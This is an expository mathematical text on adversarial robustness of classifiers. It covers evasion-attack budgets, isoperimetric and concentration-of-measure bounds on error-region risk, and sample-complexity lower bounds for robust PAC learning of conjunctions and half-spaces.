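The superscript means that $A$ may query $h$, $c$ and a sampler for $D$. The first condition requires the altered input to land in the error region with probability at least $\rho$, and the second requires the average budget to be at most $b$. The probability and the average both account for any random choices $A$ makes. The computational evasion robustness is at most $b$ if the same statement holds for an attacker that runs in polynomial time.

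Formally, the definition concerns a sequence of problems, one for each input length $n$, because "polynomial time" is not meaningful at a single length. The quantities $\mu$, $\rho$ and $b$ may all vary with $n$. For example, the threshold could stay at 1% or shrink like $1/n$. The definition requires $\mu < \rho$ because if the base error already reached the target, an attacker could succeed without changing any input.

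The definition fixes the attacker before the pair $(h,c)$, so the same attacker has to work against every eligible pair. Its behavior can depend on the classifier only through the answers to its queries. If one could choose a new attacker for each pair, one could choose a program that ignores its input and outputs a misclassified string written into its code. This program would be fast and would raise the risk to 1, though on uniformly random strings it would change $n/2$ bits on average. But it would not be a method for finding mistakes, since whoever wrote it must already have known one.

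If the inputs are bit strings, the order makes no difference for an attacker with unlimited computation. Such an attacker can query $h$ and $c$ on all $2^n$ strings, list the whole error region and find the attack on that pair that needs the smallest perturbation budget. The information-theoretic robustness of the problem is then the largest of these smallest budgets over all eligible pairs.

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody define only what it means for the robustness to be *at most* $b$. They need this upper bound, since a single successful attacker is enough to prove it. The robustness itself is the smallest $b$ for which the statement holds. Proving that this value is large is harder, because one has to show that every attacker with a smaller average budget misses the target on at least one eligible pair.

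The definition does not include a learning algorithm. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody chose this because they prove limits on robustness, and a limit on the whole problem applies to any learner whose classifiers have a base error of about $\mu$. A high robustness value does not show that a given learner is robust, because it means only that some eligible pair is hard to attack, and the learner might never produce the classifier in that pair. For positive results it makes more sense to define the robustness of a learner. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) does this by requiring the learner to output, with high probability, a classifier with low risk against computationally bounded attackers.

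An attacker who can inspect the classifier's internals can also use any successful black-box attack. But a proof that every efficient black-box attacker fails would not show that a classifier is safe after its weights have leaked. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody note that robustness could also be defined against attackers with fuller access, but they use the black-box definition because their own attacks need only black-box access.

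### What the threshold does

The three-bit example shows the effect of $\mu$. Let the truth again label every string 0, and let $\mathcal{H}$ contain the majority classifier and three others.

| The classifier outputs 1 when | Base error | Least average budget for risk 1 |
|---|---|---|
| never | 0 | infinite |
| all three bits are 1 | 1/8 | 1.5 |
| at least two bits are 1 | 1/2 | 0.625 |
| the first bit is 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 |

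If only 111 is misclassified, the attacker has to turn every input into 111, which takes 1.5 bit flips on average for a random string. If the classifier outputs the first bit, the attacker has to flip that bit in half of the inputs.

With $\mu = 1/2$, only the last two classifiers are eligible. The $\mu$-to-1 robustness of the problem is 0.625, because the budget has to be enough for both the majority classifier and the easier one. With $\mu = 1/8$, the classifier that is wrong only on 111 becomes eligible too, and the robustness rises to 1.5. If the definition allowed $\mu = 0$, the perfect classifier would also be eligible, and no finite budget would be enough.

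Raising $\mu$ can only lower the robustness value or leave it unchanged, because a higher threshold removes pairs and adds none, so an attacker that worked before still works on the pairs that remain. A bound proved for $\mu = 1\%$ also covers a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time, but not one that is wrong 0.5% of the time.

Raising $\rho$, by contrast, can only increase the robustness value or leave it unchanged, because an attacker that reaches the higher target also reaches the lower one. The computational value is never below the information-theoretic value, because polynomial-time attackers are a subset of all attackers. An efficient attack therefore gives an upper bound on both values, while an attack by exhaustive search bounds only the information-theoretic one. If the two values differ, efficient attackers need larger changes than the position of the mistakes alone would require.

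Excluding only perfect classifiers would not achieve much. A classifier that is wrong on exactly one string of $n$ uniformly random bits has base error $2^{-n}$, and the attacker has to change $n/2$ bits on average to reach that string. If $\mu$ were small enough to admit such a classifier, any problem containing one would have robustness of at least $n/2$ for $\rho = 1$, however fragile all the less accurate classifiers were.

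For efficient attackers, the threshold also determines how hard it is to find any mistake. An attacker that draws random inputs and checks them against $h$ and $c$ needs $1/\mu$ draws on average to find a mistake if the base error is exactly $\mu$. This is feasible if $\mu$ is $1/n$ but not if it is $2^{-n/2}$. Once the attacker has a misclassified string, it can substitute that string for every input. If the inputs are uniform bits, this changes $n/2$ of them on average, because the string is independent of the input it replaces and each bit differs with probability 1/2. A bound on the number of changes is therefore interesting only if it is well below $n/2$. For product distributions, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody prove one that grows only like $\sqrt{n}$ when $\mu$ and $\rho$ are fixed.

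If the error region consists entirely of inputs that $D$ never generates, the base error is 0, which is below the threshold, so the pair is not eligible. This holds even if an attacker could push every input into the error region by changing one bit. Bounds on $\mu$-to-$\rho$ robustness do not apply to such a classifier, so its perfect accuracy on inputs from $D$ should not count as evidence that it is robust.

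### From the risk curve to the average budget

For a fixed pair $(h,c)$, the error-region risk is a curve that rises with the worst-case budget $r$. This curve determines the least average budget for every target. In the case $\rho = 1$, the least average budget is the error-region robustness, which Mahloujifar and colleagues express as

$$\mathrm{Rob}(h,c) = \int_0^\infty \big(1 - \mathrm{Risk}_r(h,c)\big)\,dr.$$

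This generalizes the sum that Diochnos and colleagues derived for bit strings, and it again gives 0.625 for the majority classifier. It holds because the distance to the error region is non-negative, and the average of any non-negative quantity equals the integral over all $r \ge 0$ of the probability that the quantity exceeds $r$.

When the target is below 1, the attacker can save effort by leaving the most expensive inputs alone. Write $B_\rho(h,c)$ for the least average budget that raises the risk to $\rho$. Then

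$$B_\rho(h,c) = \int_0^\infty \max\big(0,\; \rho - \mathrm{Risk}_r(h,c)\big)\,dr.$$

Mahloujifar and colleagues prove this formula for targets that equal the risk at some budget $\ell$, in the equivalent form $\rho\,\ell - \int_0^\ell \mathrm{Risk}_r\,dr$. Their attacker chooses a fixed set of inputs with total probability at least $\rho$ and moves each one to the error region. Extending the formula to every target requires letting the attacker make random choices, as the definition of $\mu$-to-$\rho$ robustness does.

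The extension has a short proof. Let $M$ be the distance by which an attacker moves a random input. The attacker can succeed by moving the input at most $r$ only if the error region contains a point within distance $r$ of that input, so the probability of succeeding this way is at most $\mathrm{Risk}_r$. If the attacker succeeds with probability at least $\rho$, then $M > r$ with probability at least $\rho - \mathrm{Risk}_r$. Integrating this bound over $r$ shows that the average of $M$ is at least $B_\rho(h,c)$.

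An attacker with unlimited computation can achieve this minimum. It attacks the inputs closest to the error region first and stops when the total probability of success reaches $\rho$. If attacking every input at the last distance would overshoot the target, it attacks each of them with just enough probability. (In a continuous space a nearest mistake may not exist, but the attacker can come as close to the minimum as it likes.)

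Take the majority classifier and $\rho = 0.9$. The risk is 1/2 for budgets below 1 and 7/8 for budgets from 1 up to 2, so the formula gives

$$(0.9 - 0.5) + (0.9 - 0.875) = 0.425.$$

The attacker first flips one bit in each of the three strings that contain exactly one 1. This uses 0.375 bit flips on average and raises the risk to 0.875. The only remaining string is 000, which has probability 0.125 and needs two flips. Attacking it one time in five adds the 0.025 needed to reach a risk of 0.9 and adds 0.05 to the average budget. An attacker that cannot randomise would have to attack 000 every time, so it would need an average budget of 0.625 for a target of 0.9, the same as for a target of 1.

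The formula also works when the exact risk is unknown: replacing $\mathrm{Risk}_r$ with a proven lower bound on the risk at each budget gives an upper bound on the average budget. Mahloujifar and colleagues use a slightly looser inequality of this kind to turn their results about risk into results about robustness.

The integral is still a lower bound on the average budget an efficient attacker needs, since the proof of that bound applies to any attacker. But an efficient attacker may not be able to find the nearest mistake or even tell which inputs need only a small perturbation, so it may need a larger average budget.

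### Running an attack on some of the inputs

An attacker can also reach intermediate risk levels without knowing anything about the distances. Suppose that an attack raises the risk from $\mu$ to $\rho$ with average budget $b$. For each input, the attacker tosses a biased coin. It runs the attack with probability $t$ and otherwise leaves the input alone. The inputs it leaves alone are still misclassified with probability at least $\mu$, so the new risk is at least $t\rho + (1-t)\mu$ and the average budget is at most $tb$. To reach a target $\rho'$ between $\mu$ and $\rho$, it is enough to spend

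$$\frac{\rho' - \mu}{\rho - \mu}\cdot b.$$

For example, if an attacker can raise the risk from 1% to 99% by changing 100 bits on average, it can raise the risk from 1% to 50% by changing 50 bits on average. The coin toss takes almost no computation and does not depend on $h$ or $c$, so the inequality holds for a whole problem as well as a single pair, and for both versions of the definition.

This method usually flips more bits than necessary to reach the lower target. For the majority classifier, running the full attack on 80% of inputs raises the risk from 0.5 to 0.9 and flips 0.5 bits on average, while the minimum is 0.425. The coin is flipped without regard to how far each input is from a mistake, so some inputs that need few flips are left out. The attacker can reach the minimum by using the attack that flips at most one bit with probability 4/5 and the full attack with probability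 1/5. The first flips 0.375 bits on average and the second flips 0.625.

The average budget of $B_\rho$ rises faster as the target risk approaches 1, because the attacker first moves the inputs nearest the error region. Each extra percentage point of risk adds 0.01 times the distance that the newly included inputs must move. For the majority classifier, this is 0.01 bits up to a risk of 7/8 and 0.02 bits after that. The slope of the average-budget curve at $\rho$ is therefore the worst-case budget needed to reach $\rho$, except at a corner, where the slope jumps.

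An attacker that tosses coins can also keep its average budget small while making large changes to a few inputs. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random strings of 1,000 bits and the classifier is wrong 1% of the time. Replacing an input with an unrelated misclassified string changes 500 bits on average. If the attacker does this to a randomly chosen 2% of inputs, its average budget is 10 bits, and the risk rises from 1% to about 3%. This doesn't show that ten-bit changes are enough to triple the error rate, because the attacker leaves 98% of the inputs untouched and replaces the others entirely.

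### Is an average budget the right measure?

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody build on an earlier model that limited the attacker to a fixed fraction of the positions in every attack. They instead limit the expected number of changes, which they describe as more natural for the robustness of learners. This limit is consistent with error-region robustness, which is itself an average distance. It also suits an attacker whose effort is limited in total across many inputs, such as a spammer who has to rewrite thousands of messages and can spend longer on a few of them.

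The average budget is less suitable if someone inspects each input separately. A person who compares an altered image with the original will notice a large change, however little the attacker changed the other images, so the worst-case budget matters in that case. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, define both budgets and call the average one the "weaker condition", since an attacker that meets it may still change some inputs by far more than the average.

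Markov's inequality limits how often this can happen. It says that a non-negative quantity with average $b$ exceeds $b/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. Take any attack with average budget $b$ and success probability $\rho$, and cap it at $b/\delta$: whenever the attack would move an input farther than that, the attacker leaves the input unchanged. This spoils at most a fraction $\delta$ of the attempts, so the capped attack still succeeds with probability at least $\rho - \delta$. In terms of the risk curve,

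$$\mathrm{Risk}_{b/\delta}(h,c) \ge \rho - \delta.$$

The capped attack is also efficient if the original attack was, because the attacker only has to measure the change before submitting the altered input.

How much this guarantees depends on the target risk. If an attack reaches a risk of 0.99 with an average budget of 20 bits, then taking $\delta = 0.1$ shows that it still reaches 0.89 when it can change at most 200 bits in any input. The crude attack above reaches only 3%, so the inequality guarantees a risk above the 1% base error only if $\delta$ is below 0.02, which means a cap of over 500 bits. The objection that an attacker may change many bits in a few inputs is therefore serious for small increases in risk, but much weaker for attacks that bring the risk close to 1, because those attacks must make nearly every input fail.

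A few distant inputs can make the worst-case budget much larger than the average. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, another 98% lie one bit away from a mistake, and the remaining 1% lie 100 bits away. Raising the risk to 1 takes 1.98 bits on average, but the attacker needs a worst-case budget of 100 bits. Raising it to only 0.99 takes a worst-case budget of one bit. So no general argument could replace the factor $1/\delta$ in Markov's inequality with something much smaller.

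For inputs with independent coordinates, however, Etesami and colleagues give an attack with a worst-case budget proportional to $\sqrt{n \ln(1/(\mu\delta))}$, where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. The attack runs in polynomial time even when $\mu$ and $\delta$ shrink like one over a polynomial in $n$. With a base error of 1%, reducing the permitted failure rate from 1% to 0.01% increases this expression by only about 22%, whereas the cap from Markov's inequality would grow a hundredfold. For these distributions, then, an attack can meet an average budget without relying on very large changes to a few inputs.

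In other settings, the choice of measure can change which of two classifiers looks more robust. Suppose both have a base error of 1%. For the first, the other 99% of inputs are all 10 bits from a mistake. For the second, 90% of all inputs are 5 bits from a mistake and the remaining 9% are 50 bits away.

| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average budget for risk 1 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
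| Average budget for risk 0.9 | 8.9 | 4.45 |
| Risk with at most 5 bits per input | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| Risk with at most 10 bits per input | 1 | 0.91 |

The first classifier is more robust when measured by average budget, slightly for a target of 1 and by a factor of two for a target of 0.9. It is also far more robust if the attacker may change at most five bits in any input. But if the limit is ten bits, every attack on the first classifier succeeds, while the second still gets 9% of inputs right.

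## Risk and budget for attackers with unlimited computation

An attacker with unlimited computation succeeds on an input whenever a misclassified point lies within its budget of that input, so for a given budget its success rate depends only on the size and shape of the error region. A designer may have a good estimate of the size, which is the base error $\mu$, but usually knows little about the shape. Diochnos and colleagues therefore consider the shape that is best for the defender. If even that region is close to most inputs, so is every other error region of the same size.

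### The region that is hardest to reach

The error-region risk at $r$ is the probability of the error region after enlarging it by $r$. Isoperimetric inequalities describe which sets grow least when enlarged. The best-known one is that a disc has the shortest boundary of any plane shape with the same area, so adding a thin border to a disc adds the least area.

Harper proved in 1966 that, for uniformly random bit strings, the sets that grow least are Hamming balls, which consist of all strings within a fixed Hamming distance of a central string. Diochnos and colleagues use a sharper form of this result that Nigmatullin published in 1967.

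Two of the three-bit classifiers from earlier show the difference. Both are wrong on half of all strings. The majority classifier's mistakes form a Hamming ball around 111, and a one-bit budget raises its risk only to 7/8. The other classifier outputs the first bit, so it is wrong on every string that starts with 1. Flipping the first bit of any other string produces one of these, so a one-bit budget raises the risk to 1.

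### The bound for uniform bits

To state the theorem for every $\mu$, Diochnos and colleagues need balls whose outermost layer may be incomplete. Let

$$\mathrm{BSize}(k,\lambda) = 2^{-n}\left(\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{n}{i} + \lambda\binom{n}{k}\right), \qquad 0 \le \lambda < 1.$$

This is the probability of all strings with fewer than $k$ ones, plus a fraction $\lambda$ of the strings with exactly $k$ ones. Every $\mu$ between 0 and 1 corresponds to exactly one pair $(k,\lambda)$. Their Theorem 4.7 says that if $h$ has base error $\mu = \mathrm{BSize}(k,\lambda) > 0$, then for every whole number $r$

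$$\mathrm{Risk}_r(h,c) \ge \mathrm{BSize}(k+r,\lambda).$$

The error region therefore grows at least as fast as a ball that gains one full layer per bit of budget. For the majority classifier, $\mu = 1/2$ gives $k = 2$ and $\lambda = 0$, so the bound at $r = 1$ is $\mathrm{BSize}(3,0) = 7/8$, which equals the exact risk.

The proof enlarges the region one bit at a time. Nigmatullin's inequality gives a lower bound on the number of strings in a set that have a neighbour outside it. Diochnos and colleagues convert this into a lower bound on the number of strings outside the set that have a neighbour inside, which are the strings added by an extra bit of budget. They then apply the inequality to the enlarged set, and repeat this $r$ times. The proof depends on $h$ and $c$ only through the size of the region where they disagree, so the theorem covers every classifier and every ground truth on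 uniform bits.

For large $n$ the bound has a simpler form. The number of ones in a random string has mean $n/2$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{n}/2$, and its distribution is close to normal. Adding $r$ layers to a ball moves its edge by $2r/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations. If $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $t$, then approximately

$$\mathrm{Risk}_r(h,c) \ge \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \frac{2r}{\sqrt{n}}\right).$$

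Equivalently, a worst-case budget of about $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{n}\,\big(\Phi^{-1}(\rho) - \Phi^{-1}(\mu)\big)$ bits is enough to raise the risk from $\mu$ to $\rho$. A second formula holds at every $n$, without a normal approximation. If $\mu \le 1/2 \le \rho$, it is enough to change

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{n\ln(1/\mu)}{2}} + \sqrt{\frac{n\ln(1/(1-\rho))}{2}}$$

bits. Diochnos and colleagues tabulate the results for a classifier that is wrong on 1% of inputs. The last column below converts them to bits for $n = 10{,}000$, where $\sqrt{n} = 100$.

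| Attacker's goal, from a base error of 0.01 | Every $n$ | Limit of large $n$ | Bits at $n = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk 0.99, worst-case budget | under $3.04\sqrt{n}$ | under $2.34\sqrt{n}$ | 234 (304 by the formula for every $n$) |
| Risk 0.50, worst-case budget | under $1.52\sqrt{n}$ | under $1.17\sqrt{n}$ | 117 (152) |
| Risk 1, average budget | under $1.53\sqrt{n}$ | under $1.17\sqrt{n}$ | 117 (153) |

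They also computed the Hamming-ball bound directly for inputs of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 bits. The results matched the limiting values to the precision shown, so the smaller figures are the realistic ones at these lengths. An attacker who may change 2.3% of a 10,000-bit input can raise a classifier's error rate from 1% to 99%. This budget, as a percentage of the input, falls from about 7.4% for 1,000 bits to about 0.74% for 100,000, because $\sqrt{n}$ grows more slowly than $n$.

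The last row follows from summing $1 - \mathrm{Risk}_r$ over all budgets, which gives the average distance to the error region. In the limit, that average is at most

$$\sqrt{n}\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\mu)}{2} + \mu\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\right).$$

(The paper prints this formula without the first minus sign, which would make the bound negative for small $\mu$. The proof gives the version above.)

No better bound can hold for all classifiers, because some error regions are Hamming balls. Suppose the correct label for every 10,000-bit string is 0, and the classifier outputs 1 if a string has at most 4,884 ones. Its base error is just over 1%. A typical string has about 5,000 ones, so the attacker has to turn about 116 of them into zeros. The all-ones string needs 5,116 flips, so the worst-case budget must be that large for the risk to reach exactly 1, even though the average budget is about 117.

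Other classifiers can be far more fragile than the theorem guarantees. The full conjunction from the earlier example is wrong on about one in a million 100-bit strings, and a budget of ten bits raises its risk to about 0.59. For the same $n$, $\mu$ and $r$, the theorem guarantees a risk of only about 0.0035. The conjunction's mistakes are spread out so that a typical string is within a few flips of one, while a Hamming ball of the same size is far from almost all strings.

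### Beyond uniform bits

Exact isoperimetric inequalities are known for only a few distributions. Mahloujifar and colleagues show that a rougher property, concentration of measure, is enough. They describe it with the concentration function $\alpha(b)$, the largest probability that can lie farther than $b$ from a set of probability at least 1/2. If $\alpha(b)$ is small for a small $b$, almost every input is within $b$ of any given set of probability at least 1/2.

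An error region normally has a probability well below 1/2, so the attack needs two stages. Suppose first that the error region's probability $\mu$ is greater than $\alpha(b_1)$. Then a budget of $b_1$ raises the risk above 1/2. If it did not, the set $S$ of inputs farther than $b_1$ from the error region would have probability at least 1/2, so all but $\alpha(b_1)$ of the space would lie within $b_1$ of $S$. Since $\mu > \alpha(b_1)$, some misclassified input would then lie within $b_1$ of $S$, which contradicts the definition of $S$. Once the enlarged region covers half the space, a further budget of $b_2$ extends it to all but $\alpha(b_2)$ of the space. The total budget $b_1 + b_2$ therefore raises the risk to at least $1 - \alpha(b_2)$.

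To get numbers from this, one needs to know how fast $\alpha$ falls. In a normal Lévy family, named after the mathematician Paul Lévy, there are constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ such that the concentration function in dimension $n$ satisfies

$$\alpha_n(b) \le k_1 e^{-k_2 b^2 n}.$$

This form assumes distances scaled so that two random inputs are typically about 1 apart. For inputs from such a family, Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that the risk reaches 1/2 if

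$$b > \frac{\sqrt{\ln(k_1/\mu)}}{\sqrt{k_2 n}},$$

and that it reaches a higher target $\rho$ if

$$b > \frac{\sqrt{\ln(k_1/\mu)} + \sqrt{\ln(k_1/(1-\rho))}}{\sqrt{k_2 n}}.$$

Their printed theorem puts both logarithms in the second condition under a single root, which would be a smaller budget. The proof adds the budgets of the two stages and so supports only the sum of two roots, which is also how Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*, restate the result. A third part of the theorem bounds the average budget for any target $\rho$ from 1/2 to 1:

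$$B_\rho(h,c) \le \frac{(1-\mu)\sqrt{\ln(k_1/\mu)} + \tfrac{1}{2}k_1\sqrt{\pi}\;\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\sqrt{\ln(k_1/(1-\rho))}\right)}{\sqrt{k_2 n}}.$$

The error function, written erf, never exceeds 1, so the bound stays finite even for $\rho = 1$.

With a constant base error, all these budgets shrink like $1/\sqrt{n}$. The hypercube results use unscaled Hamming distance, under which two random $n$-bit strings differ in about $n/2$ places. Multiplying the $1/\sqrt{n}$ budgets by $n$ converts them to that distance and gives the $\sqrt{n}$ of the hypercube results.

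The list of normal Lévy families is long. It includes the uniform distributions on the sphere, the ball and the solid cube, Gaussian distributions, random rotations under a suitable distance, random permutations under Hamming distance, and every product distribution under Hamming distance. For product distributions, Mahloujifar and colleagues quote an inequality due to Michel Talagrand, which in terms of risk is

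$$\mathrm{Risk}_r(h,c) \ge 1 - \frac{e^{-r^2/n}}{\mu}.$$

With $\mu = 0.01$ and $r = 3.04\sqrt{n}$, the right-hand side is 0.99. So the figure that Diochnos and colleagues obtained for uniform bits at every $n$ also holds for any $n$ independent coordinates, such as biased bits or real-valued measurements. But the attacker may change each chosen coordinate to any permitted value, so a small Hamming distance can still involve large changes. The pixels of a photograph are not independent, so whether images are concentrated is a separate question.

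The average budget for a product distribution has an even shorter proof. Let $f(x)$ be the Hamming distance from $x$ to the error region, and let $a$ be its average. Changing one coordinate changes $f$ by at most 1. For such a function, McDiarmid's inequality says that the probability of falling $t$ or more below the average is at most $e^{-2t^2/n}$. But $f$ is zero on the error region, which has probability $\mu$, so $\mu \le e^{-2a^2/n}$. Rearranging gives

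$$a \le \sqrt{\frac{n\ln(1/\mu)}{2}}.$$

For a base error of 1%, this is about $1.52\sqrt{n}$. Mahloujifar and colleagues use the argument for poisoning attacks, where the coordinates are training examples, but it applies equally to the coordinates of a single input.

The budget stays small even when the base error $\mu$ is much lower than 1%, because $\mu$ appears inside a logarithm. On uniform strings of 10,000 bits, reducing $\mu$ from one in a hundred to one in a million only raises the budget needed for a risk of 1/2 from about 116 bits to 238. If $\mu$ shrinks like one over a polynomial in $n$, the budget is of order $\sqrt{n \log n}$. If $\mu = e^{-\sqrt{n}}$, it is of order $n^{3/4}$, which is still a vanishing fraction of the input. Mahloujifar and colleagues show that a vanishing fraction is enough whenever $\mu$ is at least $e^{-o(n)}$, where $o(n)$ is any quantity that grows more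 slowly than $n$. If $\mu$ is exponentially small in $n$, the argument only guarantees an attack that changes a constant fraction of the input.

### Spheres, Gaussians and the choice of set

Gilmer and colleagues had already used the isoperimetric argument on the sphere, where caps are the sets that grow least. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that the proof covers any classification problem with inputs distributed uniformly on a sphere, not just the two-sphere task. If a classifier on the unit sphere has constant base error, the average distance from an input to the error region is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$.

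This makes it possible to compare Gilmer and colleagues' trained network with the best possible error region. The network made no errors on 20 million random points in 500 dimensions, which is consistent with a base error of around $10^{-7}$. A cap of that probability would lie about 0.23 from a typical point. The search found errors at an average distance of 0.18, so if the true base error is near $10^{-7}$, the network's error region is not much closer to typical inputs than the best-shaped region would be. The comparison is rough because nobody knows the true base error and the search may have missed closer errors, but it suggests that rearranging the same number of errors would make the network only slightly more robust.

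Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved a similar result for Gaussian inputs, but for prediction change. The same geometric argument applies to both definitions, depending on which set one enlarges. Enlarging the error region bounds the error-region risk, while enlarging the set of inputs that $h$ labels 1 shows how many inputs lie near a change of prediction, which is why the Gaussian result also applies to perfect classifiers. Mahloujifar and colleagues observe that the Gaussian proof also works for error regions, and they use concentration to bound the prediction-change risk.

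The same enlargement argument applies to the set of inputs whose true label is 1. Suppose that the inputs are uniform bits and that each of two true labels has probability at least 1%. Then an attacker with a budget of $2.34\sqrt{n}$ bits can change the true label of at least 98% of inputs, so truth proximity fails for nearly every input. At the same budget, the theorem guarantees a risk of 0.99 for a classifier with 1% error. It still guarantees that the altered input is misclassified, but not that the input keeps its original true label, as it would in the usual examples with photographs.

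### How accurate a classifier has to be

The bound can also be read in the other direction, as a condition on the base error. To keep the risk at 1/2 or below against a worst-case budget $r$ on uniform bits, a classifier needs approximately

$$\mu \le \Phi\!\left(-\frac{2r}{\sqrt{n}}\right).$$

For $r = 3\sqrt{n}$ this is $\Phi(-6)$, or about $10^{-9}$. The formula that holds for every $n$ gives the weaker requirement $\mu \le e^{-18}$, or about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$. A designer would normally want a risk far below 1/2, which requires a much smaller $\mu$.

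| Worst-case budget | Bits at $n = 10{,}000$ | Largest base error for risk 1/2 | Largest base error for risk 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{n}$ | 100 | $0.023$ | $8 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| $2\sqrt{n}$ | 200 | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| $3\sqrt{n}$ | 300 | $1 \times 10^{-9}$ | $4 \times 10^{-17}$ |

These values are necessary but not sufficient, because a classifier that meets them can still be fragile if its mistakes are badly placed, as those of the full conjunction are. The condition is also hard to check. Being 95% confident that the base error is below $10^{-9}$ requires testing about three billion random inputs and finding no mistakes.

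### What that accuracy costs in training examples

A learner with a limited number of labelled examples may be unable to reach such a low base error. Diochnos and colleagues (2019) use this to show that robust learning can require far more data than ordinary learning. They work with PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, in which a learner receives $m$ random labelled inputs and must, with probability at least $1-\delta$, output a classifier with risk at most $\varepsilon$. The robust version replaces the ordinary risk with the error-region risk at $r$.

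Their argument starts with two possible ground truths, $c_1$ and $c_2$, that disagree only on a set of small probability $p$. If none of the training examples falls in this set, the examples are the same under either truth, so the learner cannot tell which is correct. At each point of the set, any classifier it outputs must disagree with $c_1$ or $c_2$, so its base error is at least $p/2$ for one of the two.

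For example, let $c_1$ be a monotone conjunction of 27 variables on uniform bits, and let $c_2$ add one more variable to it. They disagree with probability $2^{-28} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{-9}$. Any hypothesis has an error of at least half that on one of them, which is more than the $10^{-9}$ allowed for a budget of $3\sqrt{n}$ bits. To fail with probability at most 5%, the learner would need about 620 million examples. With the same confidence, the 7,232 examples in the FIND-S experiments were enough for an ordinary error of 1%.

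More generally, a learner with $m$ examples may be left with a base error of order $1/m$, and the attacker can then bring the risk to 0.99 with a budget of order $\sqrt{n \ln m}$. To resist a budget of $r$, the learner therefore needs

$$m \ge 2^{\Omega(r^2/n)}$$

examples, where $\Omega$ hides a constant factor in the exponent. This holds even if the learner only has to keep the risk at or below 0.9 and may fail in 49% of training runs. (For classifiers that make random choices, the authors prove it for a risk of 0.49, because guessing between two labels at random already gives a risk of 1/2.)

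The number of examples a learner needs depends on the attacker's budget $r$. If the attacker may change a fixed small fraction of the coordinates, this number grows exponentially with $n$. With $r = n^{3/4}$ it grows at least like $2^{\Omega(\sqrt{n})}$, and with $r = \sqrt{n}\,(\log n)^2$ it still grows faster than any polynomial. With $r = 3\sqrt{n}$ the bound is a constant, though possibly a very large one, as in the conjunction example. According to the paper's summary, sublinear perturbations make the number of examples exponential in $n$. The theorem proves this for a learner that has to resist every sublinear budget, which is a stronger requirement than resisting any particular one.

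The theorem requires a normal Lévy family and a class of ground truths that contains pairs that disagree with very small probability, down to about $2^{-\Theta(n)}$. Half-spaces, which classify points by which side of a flat boundary they lie on, meet these requirements under Gaussian inputs. A polynomial number of examples is enough to learn them when there is no attacker. Diochnos and colleagues show that the difficulty affects at least half of them. The argument fails if the learner can identify the ground truth exactly, as FIND-S did for short targets.

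Collecting more data does not protect the learner if the attacker can also tamper with the training data. The attacker can remove every training example on which $c_1$ and $c_2$ disagree. This adds no false labels and, if the two disagree with probability $n^{-10}$, removes only about that fraction of the data. The learner then cannot tell which of the two is correct, however many examples it started with. An evasion attack with a budget of order $\sqrt{n \log n}$ then raises the risk to 0.99. The paper concludes that PAC learning is impossible under this combined attack for any amount of data.

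### A logarithmic threshold for conjunctions

Diochnos and colleagues left open the question of how small a budget can make the number of examples needed grow faster than any polynomial. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, which appeared later in 2019, answers this for monotone conjunctions on uniform bits. A polynomial number of examples is enough if the attacker may change $O(\log n)$ bits, but not if its budget grows faster than $\log n$, a threshold far below $\sqrt{n}$.

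FIND-S helps to explain the threshold. It removes a variable only when a positive example rules it out, so its conjunction always includes every variable of the target. If the target has only a few times $\log n$ variables, a polynomial number of random strings will include enough positive examples to remove all the others, and the algorithm finds the target exactly. If the target is much longer, the algorithm may return a poor approximation. But the target outputs 1 on every string the approximation gets wrong, so an attacker must change about half of the target's variables to reach one, which is rarely possible with a logarithmic budget.

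With a larger budget, a target can be too long to learn but short enough to attack. Take $n = 10{,}000$ and $r = 300$ again, and suppose the truth is one of two conjunctions of 600 variables each, with no variable in common. A random string satisfies at least one of them with probability about $2^{-599}$, so a learner would need roughly $10^{180}$ examples for an even chance of seeing a positive label. But the attacker can satisfy a given conjunction whenever at most 300 of its 600 variables are 0, which is true for just over half of all strings. For about three quarters of strings, it can satisfy at least one conjunction while the other remains false. The two conjunctions then disagree on the altered string, so the classifier's label is wrong under one of them. Whatever classifier the learner outputs, its risk is therefore at least about 3/8 under one of the two conjunctions.

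*Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* uses this construction to prove a general lower bound. For any constant $\kappa < 2$ and any budget $r$ up to $n/4$, a sample of $2^{\kappa r}$ strings is too small once $n$ is large enough. The bound also holds for any class that contains the monotone conjunctions, including decision lists and half-spaces on bit strings. The isoperimetric argument gave a lower bound of only hundreds of millions of examples at the same budget. It is weaker here because it must hold even for the best-shaped error region, while the conjunction argument uses two truths chosen to be both hard to tell apart and easy to attack.

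Label queries help only if the learner can ask about the right inputs. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* studies a learner that can request the correct labels of strings close to its training examples. For conjunctions on uniform bits, this learner still needs a number of random examples exponential in $r$, and the threshold remains logarithmic. Near a typical training example, a long conjunction is 0 everywhere, so local queries reveal little about it. A learner that can query any string can identify the conjunction exactly, which leaves no errors for the attacker to exploit.

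A learner that must handle every possible distribution cannot, in general, guarantee robustness to even one flipped bit. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* gives an example in which the first two bits of every input are always equal. One possible truth outputs the first bit and the other outputs the second, so no amount of data can distinguish them. The learner can achieve a base error of zero by choosing either. But the attacker can flip one of the two bits, producing an input that $D$ never generates and on which the truths disagree. Under at least one of the truths, the classifier then has a risk of at least 1/2. The paper extends this to every nontrivial class of ground truths, showing that no learner can guarantee robustness to a single flipped bit on all distributions with a polynomial number of examples. A class is trivial if it contains at most two functions and any two functions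 in it disagree on every input.
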